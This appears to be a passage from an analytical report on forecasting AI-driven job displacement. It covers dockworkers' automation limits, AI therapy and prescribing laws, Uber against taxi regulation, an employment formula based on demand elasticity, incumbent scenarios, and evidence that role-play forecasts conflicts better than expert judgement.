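The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. In October 2024 about 20,000 of them struck for three days, in their first coastwide strike since 1977, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. They returned to work with a promise of higher pay but no agreement on automation. Talks broke down over automation in November, and the two sides settled in January 2025, shortly before a second strike deadline. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had publicly backed the union.

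The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) announced that nearly 99 percent of the members who voted approved the contract. It runs until September 30, 2030, and raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63.

The text of USMX's *Master Contract*, published by the United States Maritime Alliance, which bargains for the port employers, shows what the union won:

- Employers may not build fully automated terminals, which the contract defines as "devoid of human interaction", or use remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships.
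- Employers may not use automation or AI for clerical work.
- New remote-controlled cranes for stacking containers need at least one operator per machine when the terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time.
- Other new technology needs the union's agreement or an arbitrator's ruling.

The last clause slows employers down without giving the union a veto. The contract allows 120 days for local talks, 30 for a joint committee, 30 to send the dispute to arbitration and 30 for the arbitrator to rule after the hearing, a total of about seven months plus the hearing.

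An employer that breaks the technology rules owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is roughly the basic pay of 28 full-time dockworkers at the top rate for 2029. A terminal operator that could replace several hundred workers might find it worthwhile to pay the fine. The stronger deterrent is the union's right to stop work if the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation.

Partial automation continues. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it already has, Labor Notes reports. The final contract leaves staffing on existing cranes unchanged, although Labor Notes had reported before the full text came out that the promise of one job per crane would cover them.

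On the West Coast, where dockworkers belong to a different union, the Long Beach Container Terminal uses driverless trucks and cranes. The technology therefore works well enough for at least one large American port, and the contract is probably the main reason that eastern ports don't have it. Long Beach may also handle enough cargo to justify an investment that wouldn't be worthwhile at smaller ports.

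According to Labor Notes, the union kept an existing ban on full automation. If the ban was in the previous contract, which began in 2018, the union will have held off full automation for twelve years by 2030. But the pay rise gives employers more reason to automate when the contract ends. Replacing one full-time worker at the top rate with a machine would have saved about $81,000 a year in straight-time pay in 2024 and will save about $131,000 in 2030. Old limits on bank branches similarly made cash machines more attractive.

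The union has also accepted payment for lost work. Containers replaced much of the work of loading ships by hand, and since 1960 shippers have paid a "container royalty" on cargo that arrives already packed in them. An arbitration board set the first rates at between 35 cents and $1 a ton, with the highest rate for ships fitted to carry the most containers. The royalty gave dockworkers a share of the savings but did not stop the spread of containers.

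The dispute was openly about income and jobs, but both sides also made claims about the public interest. USMX argued in *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future of the Maritime* (2024) that ports have little new land and must move more cargo through their existing terminals. If that is right, part of the burden of protecting dockworkers from automation falls on consumers through slower or more expensive shipping.

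### Therapists, doctors and lawyers

Licensing rules for AI outside imaging are moving in both directions. Illinois banned AI therapy on August 1, 2025, after Nevada passed a similar law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, only a licensed professional may provide therapy, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect emotions or make treatment decisions on its own.

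Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* quotes Mario Treto, the head of the state's licensing department, defending the law as protecting patients from "computer programs that pull information from all corners of the internet". This is a serious argument, because a distressed client may not recognise bad advice and a chatbot has no licence that the state can revoke.

The law also protects therapists' incomes, and it goes further than safety alone requires. It has no procedure for a company to prove its system safe and win approval, whereas the FDA approves some software that reads medical images on its own. But the law also stops therapists from using AI to treat more clients, so it protects the amount of work available to therapists better than it protects clinics' profits.

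Utah officials removed a similar barrier, making it the first state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, in a pilot with the company Doctronic, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). State and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state's medical board wants the pilot halted.

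Authorising prescription refills scored as fully exposed to AI but was missing from Anthropic's usage records. A company began offering the service with AI once Utah waived its rules, which suggests that the law explained at least part of that gap. The pilot also shows that licensing protects a profession only as long as officials choose not to waive it. Doctors on the board could object to the waiver but couldn't prevent it.

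Lawyers could resist automation under existing law, because US states already forbid people to practise law without a licence. In January 2023 the start-up DoNotPay dropped a plan for its software to coach a defendant through a traffic hearing by earpiece. Its founder said that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution.

### Why taxi permits failed

Many cities protected taxi owners by limiting the number of taxis, and in New York a permit, called a medallion, cost more than $1 million in 2014. Uber's app avoided these limits by letting customers order a car that was not a taxi. This threatened permit owners and taxi firms, but it did not automate driving, because Uber's drivers did the same work as taxi drivers.

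San Francisco and California regulators ordered Uber to stop in 2010, months after it launched there. It changed its name from UberCab and kept operating. In 2012 the council in Washington, DC, considered a minimum fare for Uber's cars of several times the starting fare of a taxi. Customers sent tens of thousands of emails and tweets, and the council dropped the idea. California legalised ride-hailing in 2013. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, gave up a plan to cap the number of cars after Uber campaigned against it among its users.

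New York capped the number of app-based cars in 2018, but by then the city had far more of them than yellow taxis, and medallions had lost most of their value. The cap limited further growth but did not bring back the old taxi market.

By the time regulators acted, a council that banned Uber would have taken away a service that voters used every week, whereas Illinois banned AI therapy products before most people had tried one. Many taxi rules also covered only cars hailed in the street, and ordering through an app looked more like booking a private car. Police would have had to identify thousands of ordinary cars to enforce a ban.

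Regulators kept much of the old system's protection for passengers. California, for example, required ride-hailing companies to carry insurance and check drivers' criminal records, but it did not extend to them the limits on vehicle numbers that had protected permit owners. Regulators can therefore stop protecting incumbents while still protecting the public, which is usually easier to defend.

The taxi industry did better where the law restricted ride-hailing more tightly. Uber left Denmark in 2017 after a new law required taximeters and other equipment in its cars. It returned in 2025 by working with licensed taxi firms, so the Danish rules kept it out for about eight years and gave the incumbents a part in its return.

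### Delay or prevention?

Lobbying, licensing or a labour contract prevents displacement only if the technology never takes over the work. If it takes over later, the forecast was wrong about the date. None of the cases has lasted long enough, or ended clearly enough, to count as prevention.

| Defence | What it held back | Length of delay | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS promise and industry lobbying | Free government tax software | About 22 years | Suspended after two seasons |
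| East and Gulf Coast port contract | Fully automated terminals | Six years, or twelve with the previous contract | In force until September 2030 |
| Illinois therapy law | AI that treats clients directly | No end date | In force since August 2025 |
| Utah prescribing rules | Refills without a doctor | Ended when the state waived them | Pilot under way in July 2026 |
| California taxi rules | Ride-hailing | Three years on paper, almost none in practice | Legal since 2013 |
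| Danish taxi law | Uber | About eight years | Uber works with licensed firms |

These delays range from almost nothing to more than two decades. They come from well-documented fights, so they can't give a reliable average. Long delays are probably overrepresented, because resistance that fails within a few months leaves less of a record.

Delaying automation can help workers a great deal even if they can't prevent it. Suppose 4 percent of an occupation's workers retire or leave each year and employers replace none of them. After twelve years the workforce would be 39 percent smaller without any layoffs. An automation ban that lasts that long can turn sudden job losses into gradual ones, provided employers stop hiring. If they keep hiring, the delay passes the losses on to younger workers.

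### What makes a defence hold

People and companies are more likely to organise against a change when the losses fall on a small group. Two companies prepared 81 percent of the returns that Americans filed with tax software in 2019, according to ProPublica, while free filing stood to save millions of people about $40 each. Vanessa Williamson of Brookings told Gioino that what is good for the many struggles in Congress against the "narrow loss of a well-funded small group". Dockworkers are a small group too, and a strike by 20,000 of them can close the ports of half the country. But taxi owners were also a small group with a lot to lose, so concentrated losses aren't enough to guarantee success.

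An existing licence helps incumbents if its wording covers the new product. Illinois could build on a definition that already reserved therapy for professionals, while taxi permits mostly didn't cover cars ordered by app. Safety claims work best when customers can't judge quality. A passenger can tell whether a ride was safe and cheap, but a patient may not know that a refill was a mistake until much later.

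Public insurers can add a second barrier by refusing to pay for a product that is legal to use. In radiology, Medicare requires a physician to do the final read, so it would not pay for a read done by software alone. Uber did not face this barrier because taxi passengers paid for their own rides.

Timing may matter as much as any of these, because a new service is easier to stop before it has many users. Direct File had fewer than 300,000 users across 25 states when the Treasury suspended it, too few to put much pressure on Congress. Uber had enough users in a single city to stop the city council from acting against it.

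Licensing may or may not protect therapists from AI. Illinois's law on AI therapy exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and people can already discuss their problems with general chatbots that don't claim to offer it either. If the state fines only companies that advertise AI therapists, therapists could still lose clients to general chatbots, because the law would protect their title more than their work. If the state tries to stop general chatbots from comforting people, it will face users who are already attached to the service, as taxi regulators did.

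## How can a forecaster put incumbent responses into the numbers?

A forecaster can start with a formula for jobs and work out how each incumbent response would change its inputs. When a bank opens more branches, a shop fills online orders or a union bars automated cranes, the response affects how much customers buy, how much labour each unit takes, or when employers can start saving labour.

### Output times labour per unit

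The number of jobs in an occupation depends on its output and the labour each unit takes. A clinic that reads 1,000 scans a week at six minutes each needs 100 hours of work. If software halves the time per scan and the number of scans doubles, the clinic still needs 100 hours.

Suppose a technology cuts the labour needed per unit to a share r of its old level. Three more inputs determine how much output grows in response: labour's share of the cost of a unit (a), pass-through (f) and the price elasticity of demand (e). The cost of a unit falls by a × (1 − r), and customers receive a share f of that saving. Employment, as a share of its old level, is then

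r × [1 − f·a·(1 − r)]^(−e)

The part in square brackets is the new price as a share of the old one. Suppose the technology cuts labour per unit by 35 percent, so r is 0.65, while labour makes up 60 percent of cost and firms pass on 80 percent of savings. Unit cost falls by 21 percent and price by 16.8 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy about 10 percent more and employment falls to 0.71 of its old level. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 32 percent more and employment falls to 0.86. The occupation keeps all its jobs only if the elasticity is at least about 2.3.

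The break-even elasticity is 1 only if labour is the whole cost and customers get the whole saving. Economists often use this figure, as Imas does in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* to explain why a firm whose workers each become ten times as productive might fire nine in ten of them or hire more. Rent, materials and retained profit keep the price from falling as fast as labour per unit, which raises the break-even point. It also rises as automation goes further. If r fell to 0.3 in the same example, the break-even elasticity would be about 2.9.

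The formula omits the cost of running the technology, so a forecaster should subtract that cost from the saving. It also omits growth in demand that would have happened without the technology. If an ageing population raises demand by 1 percent a year, the forecaster should multiply the result for year 15 by 1.16.

Labour per unit falls only as fast as employers adopt the technology. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that 24 percent of American employers used AI in October 2026, up from 17 percent in November 2025. If a quarter of an occupation's output came from employers who had cut labour per unit by 35 percent, r for the whole occupation would be 0.91 instead of 0.65. The share of employed adults using a computer at work rose from 25 percent in 1984 to 56 percent in 2003. Generative AI has spread faster, and by the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent of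 employed adults used it for their jobs.

### Estimating elasticity

Elasticity can change a forecast more than any other input, and it is usually the hardest to measure. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market with 300 people and 25 firms, in which AI systems applied for the same jobs at 70 percent of the human wage. Unemployment rose by 23.7 percentage points when firms could not change their number of positions, and by 4.1 points when they could. The rise was 7.2 points with an elasticity of 1.5 and 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4.

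Unemployment rose more in this simulation when AI was more expensive. When AI cost as much as a human worker, unemployment rose by 9.2 points. Firms dismissed nobody, but they had little reason to expand, and the AI systems, which applied for jobs continually, won many of the openings. Fofanah kept wages fixed and chose the parameters for illustration, so these figures are not estimates for any real economy, but they show how far a forecast can go wrong by holding employers' plans constant.

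For real occupations, Alex Martin Richmond of OpenAI tried to fill the gap with a language model. In *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond 2026), the model estimated, for each of more than 900 occupations, how much more of its output people would buy within two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent. The resulting price elasticities, ignoring the minus sign, run from about 0 to about 1.8. The estimate is 0.8 for home health aides and 0.3 to 0.45 for teachers, while software developers and graphic designers are near the top.

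Richmond calls these numbers rough indicators and says they are largely consistent with published research, but the published estimate for teachers, from Wisconsin, is 0.72, about twice the model's figure. Even an elasticity of 1.8 may not be enough to add jobs. By the formula, a small labour saving adds jobs at that elasticity only if labour's share of cost multiplied by pass-through is more than about 0.56, and in the example above the product is 0.48.

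### Demand that fills up

Elasticity can also change over time. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, explains why with the example of cloth. People will pay a lot for their first set of clothes, but they buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. Each possible use therefore has a highest price at which someone will buy cloth for it. At a price p, the elasticity is

e(p) = p × g(p) / [1 − G(p)]

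Here G(p) is the share of all possible uses that are worth less than p, and g(p) measures how many uses are worth almost exactly p. A price cut brings in many new uses when cloth is expensive, because most uses are still worth less than the price, but only a few when cloth is cheap, because few remain. Bessen shows that under several common distributions the elasticity is above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones.

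In the exponential distribution, the elasticity is proportional to the price. The industry in the table starts with an elasticity of 3. For simplicity, labour is its only cost and customers get the whole saving, so the price and labour per unit fall together. Everything but the elasticity starts at 100.

| Price | Elasticity | Amount bought | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 448 | 224 |
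| 33 | 1 | 739 | 246 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 1,102 | 220 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1,488 | 149 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 1,729 | 86 |

As the technology improves, jobs more than double, peak when the elasticity reaches 1, and then fall below their starting level. An economist who studied only the first three rows would conclude that automation creates jobs in this industry, and one who studied only the last three would conclude that it destroys them.

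Three American industries followed this path. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more people. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports caused part of this later fall.

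Bessen's curves fit the history of these industries very closely, but he drew them after demand was saturated. A forecaster in 1850 would have seen only the rising half of each curve. Hortaçsu and Syverson had the same problem with online shopping. Bessen therefore limits his approach to the next ten or twenty years, and expects that where AI serves the same markets as earlier computers did, elasticities will change little over that period. He also warns that past forecasts of technological unemployment reliably missed major new uses of technology.

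Elasticity stops mattering if machines take over every task. In the formula r is then zero, and so is employment, however much customers buy.

### New tasks

New kinds of work can replace some of the tasks that people lose. In the task model of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect. New tasks in which people have an advantage bring work back, which they call the reinstatement effect. A forecaster can include both in r. If d is the share of labour per unit that machines displace, and m is the share of the displaced labour that new tasks restore, then

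r = 1 − d × (1 − m)

If d is 0.35 and m is 0.5, r is 0.825 instead of 0.65. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls to 94% of its old level instead of 86%.

The value of m is very uncertain. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) uses a range of 50 to 80 percent, which means 29,000 to 46,000 new jobs for 58,000 displaced. The range is an assumption informed by past waves of automation, and the paper describes the rate of displacement as even less certain. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, found that reinstatement had weakened in the United States over the previous three decades, so a long-run average may overstate m.

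Economists disagree even about how much new work appeared in the past. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that counted employment in newly created job titles. David Autor and colleagues estimated that it rose from 3.8 percent of labour in 1990 to 11.4 percent in 2000, while Jeffrey Lin estimated that it fell from 8.2 percent to 4.4 percent over the same period.

New tasks count towards m only if they fall within the unit of the forecast. Selling loans counts in a forecast about tellers because tellers took on that work. A company that replaces its clerks and hires "AI reviewers" has also created new tasks, but a forecast about clerks should leave them out.

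A forecaster also cannot work out r from the hours a machine saves alone. Imas describes a model by Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job's output is the product of how well the worker does each task. Suppose a worker does four tasks, each to a quality of 1, so output is 1. If a machine takes over one task, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three and does each to a quality of 4/3. If the machine matches the worker's old quality, output rises to about 2.4, although only a quarter of the hours were saved. Output would still rise if the machine's quality were only 0.45. In many jobs customers won't pay for quality improvements this large, but the example shows why partial automation can make a worker more valuable.

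Employers also have more reason to automate the last few tasks in a job than the first few, because they save the whole salary only when every task is automated. A reader of Imas's essay pointed out that jobs with many tasks might therefore last for years and then disappear quickly. A forecaster who assumes r changes smoothly could miss such a drop.

### Four scenarios for incumbents

Much of what goes into the formula depends on incumbents' decisions, such as whether to pass on savings, whether to give staff new tasks and whether to fight the technology. A single set of inputs can't represent choices that lead to different outcomes, so it is better to build a scenario for each main response and give it a probability.

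Suppose an invented occupation has 100 jobs, and labour is 60 percent of cost. A new technology can cut labour per unit of output to 65 percent of its old level within five years and to 40 percent within fifteen. In the naïve forecast, output stays constant and every employer adopts the technology on schedule, so 65 jobs remain after five years and 40 after fifteen.

In the first scenario, incumbents absorb the technology and expand. They give staff some new tasks, so labour per unit falls only to 0.70 after five years and 0.50 after fifteen, and they pass on 80 percent of the savings. The elasticity is 2.5 for the first five years and 1 after that, because demand is nearing saturation. After five years, output is 48 percent higher and the occupation has 103 jobs. After fifteen, output is 66 percent higher than at the start, but the occupation has only 83 jobs.

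In another case, incumbents absorb the technology and cut staff. They pass on only 40 percent of the savings and serve a market with a demand elasticity of 0.5, so output rises by 4 percent in five years and 8 percent in fifteen. Jobs fall to 68 after five years and 43 after fifteen.

A rule or a labour contract could also block the technology for ten years. The occupation then still has 100 jobs after five years. When the block ends, incumbents follow the same path as those that cut staff, so 68 jobs are left by year 15, after five years of automating. If the technology improved during the delay, the fall would probably be steeper.

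In the last scenario, incumbents lose market share to new firms that need only a quarter of the labour per unit. The new firms take 40 percent of the market in five years and 80 percent in fifteen, while total output stays the same and the incumbents do not change how they operate. After five years, the incumbents have 60 jobs and the new firms have 10, for a total of 70. After fifteen years, each group has 20 jobs, for a total of 40.

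| Scenario | Probability | Jobs after 5 years | Jobs after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorb and expand | 30% | 103 | 83 |
| Absorb and cut staff | 35% | 68 | 43 |
| Blocked for ten years | 15% | 100 | 68 |
| Lost to entrants | 20% | 70 | 40 |
| Weighted average | | 84 | 58 |
| Naïve forecast | | 65 | 40 |

These probabilities are invented. For a real occupation, they would depend on conditions such as whether customers still need the incumbents' complementary assets. Some evidence supports the first scenario. Kellogg Insight's *The AI Tidal Wave Doesn't Have to Drown Workers* describes research that measured firms' use of AI by how often their employees mentioned it on LinkedIn, and found that firms using it more became more productive and expanded. But firms that were already growing may have had more money to spend on AI.

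In this example the naïve forecast overstates job losses proportionally much more at five years than at fifteen. It predicts a loss of 35 jobs after five years, more than twice the average of 16 across the scenarios, and a loss of 60 after fifteen years, against an average of 42. By then demand is partly saturated and the block has ended, so the incumbents have delayed more losses than they have prevented. The gap at fifteen years would be wider if expansion were more likely or the block were permanent.

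The scenarios differ widely, and none of them ends with the average of 58 jobs. There is a 55 percent chance that the occupation loses more than half its jobs within fifteen years, but only a 20 percent chance that the incumbent firms lose their market.

That 55 percent is far above the starting probability of about 12 percent that an occupation halves in twenty years. One reason is that every scenario assumes the technology works. If the technology has only an even chance of working, and the occupation would otherwise be stable, the probability of halving drops to about 28 percent. That is still more than twice the starting probability, so a forecaster would need specific evidence about the occupation to justify it.

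### Why five years can mislead

Job losses at established firms tend to show up in statistics before new firms' hiring does. Esposito and Zhang compared American industries between 1978 and 1998, when computers were spreading, and used patents relevant to each industry's occupations to measure its exposure to automation. By 1982, each standard deviation of exposure was associated with additional job losses at established firms equal to about 5 percent of the industry's 1978 employment, and with job gains at newer firms of less than 1 percent. By 1998 the newer firms seemed to have made up much of the difference, but the estimates for that year are too imprecise to be sure.

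Esposito and Zhang also simulated a 50 percent improvement in AI's efficiency. In their model, established firms need time to find customers for extra output. When the improvement arrived all at once, paid hours fell by 4.6 percent and took about three years to recover. When it was spread over seven years, hours fell by only 0.23 percent and recovered in about seven years. In both cases, hours were about 0.3 percent above their starting level after fifteen years. The speed of adoption can therefore change a five-year forecast substantially while barely affecting a fifteen-year one.

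These results are for the whole economy and depend on how people respond to being richer. In a version where people chose to work less as their incomes rose, hours were still about 0.5 percent lower after fifteen years. A single occupation can shrink permanently even if total hours recover.

### When behaviour changes the inputs

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical relationships estimated from past data can fail when policy changes, because people adjust their behaviour. For example, high inflation had historically gone with low unemployment, but when governments tried to use this link, it weakened once workers and firms came to expect inflation.

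The Lucas critique applies to the employment formula because its inputs can change with laws and competition. An estimate from the 1970s of the elasticity of demand for bank branches would have reflected behaviour under laws that stopped banks from opening them. Pass-through can change too, since a firm that cuts prices while competing with a newcomer may keep more of its savings after the newcomer has gone. A forecast can also alter its own inputs. If students believe that an occupation is doomed and stop training for it, the resulting shortage raises pay, which gives employers more reason to automate.

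Giving each scenario its own elasticity and pass-through solves part of this problem, because the inputs can then vary with incumbents' behaviour, but it doesn't help with responses the forecaster hasn't thought of. Lucas thought the problem mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasts but was fundamental when comparing policies. A five-year forecast can therefore rely on past estimates more safely than a fifteen-year one, especially if laws are about to change.

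### Long lists of conditions

A forecaster can make almost any event look unlikely by listing enough conditions for it. Suppose employment in an occupation will halve only if the technology works, it is cheap enough, it is legal, employers accept it, customers accept it, and it doesn't raise demand enough to offset the lost jobs. If each condition has a 60 percent chance, multiplying the six probabilities gives less than 5 percent.

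The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2 percent chance. Trump won the nomination. Multiplying the probabilities is sound if each one assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. *Multiple stage fallacy* argues that Silver probably erred by giving Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each of the last two stages, even if he had passed the first four. A candidate who had got that far would have been much stronger than Silver expected.

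The conditions for displacement depend on each other in the same way. If the technology works and is cheap, employers are more likely to adopt it, and if customers like it, politicians are less likely to ban it. Suppose the chances of the first five conditions, each assuming the earlier ones, are 60, 70, 80, 85 and 90 percent. The sixth stays at 60 percent, because a cheap and popular technology is also more likely to raise demand. Multiplying all six gives about 15 percent, three times the first answer. People who know the rule can still get this wrong, because it is hard to change one's beliefs enough in response to an event one has only imagined, according to a passage that the blogger jefftk quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*.

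A condition on the list may also be unnecessary. Newspaper reporters, for instance, lost jobs even though software didn't take over their work. Scenarios help because the forecaster adds the probabilities of separate routes to the same result. In the example, the 55 percent chance of halving is the chance that incumbents cut staff plus the chance that entrants win. But a forecaster who keeps adding far-fetched routes can make almost any event look likely.

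### Adaptation as an excuse

Forecasters can excuse any failed forecast by appealing to adaptation by incumbents. Someone who predicted mass job losses can say that the jobs would have gone if employers hadn't adapted, and a sceptic who sees jobs disappear can say that adaptation is still to come. Neither claim is worth much unless the person making it said beforehand what adaptation would look like in the data.

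The scenarios make this possible because they differ in output as well as jobs. After five years, output is up 48 percent if incumbents absorb and expand but only 4 percent if they absorb and cut staff. If output turned out to be up 5 percent, the forecaster would have to drop the first scenario or sharply cut its probability. Dropping it and scaling up the probabilities of the other three would lower the average for year 15 from 58 jobs to 48. The block needs an end date so that the forecaster can test it too. If it ends after ten years and nobody has adopted the technology five years later, the rule was probably not the main obstacle.

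### What a forecaster could have known in 1988

The value of 0.65 for r in the first example comes from bank tellers, whose number per urban branch fell to 0.65 of its 1988 level by 2004. Because banks also opened branches, urban teller employment ended at about 0.93 of its 1988 level. With the same illustrative values for labour's share of cost and pass-through, a forecaster who guessed an elasticity between 1 and 2 would have predicted between 0.78 and 0.94, compared with the naïve forecast of 0.65.

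That comparison makes the formula look better than it should, because a forecaster in 1988 could have estimated r but would not have known it for certain. Citibank's New York branches had had machines for a decade, so counting its tellers before and after would have given a rough figure, probably a more reliable one than the makers' claims. Labour's share of branch costs was in the banks' accounts.

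Pass-through would have been harder to estimate. Banks were by then competing on deposit interest, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected them to share their savings with customers. But banks did so partly by opening more branches, which a forecaster watching fees and interest rates would have missed.

Elasticity was the most uncertain input. If lower costs had caused all of the branch growth, the elasticity would have been about 1.9, but looser branching laws caused some of it, so the true figure was lower. In 1988 a forecaster could have compared states that had loosened their laws early with states that had not, to estimate roughly how many branches banks wanted to open once the law allowed it. The comparison would not have shown how many more branches banks opened because of cash machines.

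A forecaster in 1988 could not have known about the smartphone, but a fifteen-year forecast made then would have ended in 2003, four years before the first iPhone. Anyone who extended the same inputs to 2015 would have predicted far too many tellers.

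## How can a forecaster predict what a particular incumbent will do?

The probabilities for the four incumbent scenarios were invented. To replace them, a forecaster has to judge how likely a particular bank, union or regulator is to expand, cut staff or fight. In a 1987 survey of 59 forecasting practitioners, 85 percent said their organisations used expert opinion to predict what competitors would do, 8 percent said formal game theory and 7 percent said role-playing, according to Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002). Green wanted to know which of these methods worked.

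### Asking people or acting it out

Green used real conflicts that had already ended. Participants read a short description, usually with the names disguised, and a list of three to six possible decisions. Some participants, mostly students, picked the decision they thought most likely. Green also wrote to 558 specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of choices in which each party's best move depends on the others', but only 21 sent forecasts.

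Other students acted out the conflict. Each read about one role, then about the situation, and joined a group with one person in each role. In a dispute over nurses' pay, two students played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. The others had to accept the mediator if they hadn't settled within 30 minutes. The groups improvised until they reached a decision or ran out of time, and their decision became the forecast. Green later called this method simulated interaction.

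*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combines the results for eight conflicts, including 354 forecasts from students' opinions, 101 from game theorists and 105 from role-plays. The table gives the percentage that were right.

| Conflict | Random choice | Students' opinions | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
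| Dutch artists seeking state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker selling through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover bid for a phone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steelmaker's investment in new technology | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
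| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The supermarket, takeover and steel cases are the most similar to the decisions that matter for a displacement forecast. In the steel case, managers with competing interests had to decide whether to buy zero, one or two new plants. Across the three cases, the role-players were right 58 percent of the time and the game theorists 15 percent, half the rate expected from random choice.

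Role-play is even more accurate when a forecaster runs it several times and uses the groups' most common decision. That decision matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer did so in three.

One likely reason is that a role changes how people see the same facts. Green describes an experiment in which participants read identical papers about a legal dispute and estimated a fair judgment. Those told to act for the complainant gave different estimates from those told to act for the defendant. Role-players have this bias themselves, so they don't need to imagine it as an outside expert would. They also have to respond to what the other side does, which an expert working alone can easily neglect.

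### Doubts about the experiments

The game theorists were unpaid volunteers who spent less than 40 minutes on most of their forecasts, and Green found no evidence that any of them had built a formal model. The experiments therefore tested the quick opinions of people who know game theory, and a careful model might do better. Green's earlier paper cites a 1992 model of how existing firms respond to a newcomer. The model matched firms' actual behaviour in more situations than a rival model did, but its makers didn't report how many situations. Other researchers expect game theory to work best when a few firms know one another well and compete repeatedly, as large banks do. But the game theorists who spent longer on Green's problems were no more accurate, and neither were those with more experience.

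Eight conflicts is also a small sample. Role-players beat game theorists in all eight, which would have a 1 in 256 chance if the methods were equally good. The size of their advantage is much less certain, because each conflict had only 10 to 22 role-plays.

A more practical objection is that the right answer was always on the list, and Green compiled most of the lists after the conflicts had ended. Someone forecasting retail in 1995 would have had to think of "use the shops as warehouses" before any role-player could choose it. Green also asked five people to rate how useful each option was as a forecast, and in three conflicts most of them thought no option fully matched what had happened. Role-play still scored highest on those ratings, with 6.6 out of 10 against 4.3 for game theorists and 4.1 for random choice.

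This small circle of researchers ran all of these tests. Scott Armstrong, who later wrote papers with Green, supplied four of the conflicts in Green's first paper and most of their role-plays. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, argued that the flaws in Green's design favoured game theory, so role-play's true lead was probably larger. Other commentators suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better. Green then added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had chosen to study. The game theorists improved to 39 percent, and the role-players scored 63 percent. This is a fair answer to the commentators, but a replication by a sceptic would be stronger evidence.

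Armstrong judges role-play most useful when two parties in conflict are responding to a large change. That fits a union and an employer facing automation better than a bank deciding on its own how many branches to keep.

### Structured analogies

Experts often reason from past cases, but they tend to use only the first one that comes to mind. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a stricter procedure. To predict what will happen to the dockworkers' ban on fully automated terminals when their contract ends in 2030, an expert would list similar disputes, rate how similar each one is, and note which possible outcome it suggests. The container royalty of 1960, for example, suggests that the union will give way in return for money. Someone else then turns the ratings into a forecast, perhaps by taking the outcome of the most similar case, so that the expert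 can't override the list with a gut feeling.

When forecasting the outcomes of eight conflicts, experts who used the procedure were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for experts who relied on their own judgement. Among those who used the procedure, experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time, about as often as the student role-players. But few experts on a new technology will have direct experience of a close precedent.

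Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, tested a simpler version with 55 experts and two schemes run by a European government. One scheme subsidised students' laptops, and the experts had to predict what share of students would buy one. Using analogies made forecasts 8.4 percent more accurate on average than unaided judgement. For five experts who discussed their analogies for an evening, the improvement was 54.4 percent, which Nikolopoulos and colleagues reduced to 40.6 percent in the published paper. That result rests on a single group, and Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration didn't help. The study also measured how many people took up an offer, which is closer to predicting what customers will do than what incumbents will do.

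The choice of analogies can determine the forecast in advance. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to what they called "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but called the execution "disturbingly flawed". Describing the target as an alarm invites comparisons with false alarms. Similarly, an expert who groups AI with overhyped technologies will think of different precedents from one who groups it with technologies that replaced clerks.

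### Business war games

In a business war game, managers split into teams that play their own company, its rivals and sometimes a regulator, and respond to one another over several rounds. This is role-play by people who know the industry, so it ought to predict decisions at least as well as role-play by Green's students. There is little evidence that it does, and much of that evidence is Armstrong's remark that people in the military, law and business have claimed successes.

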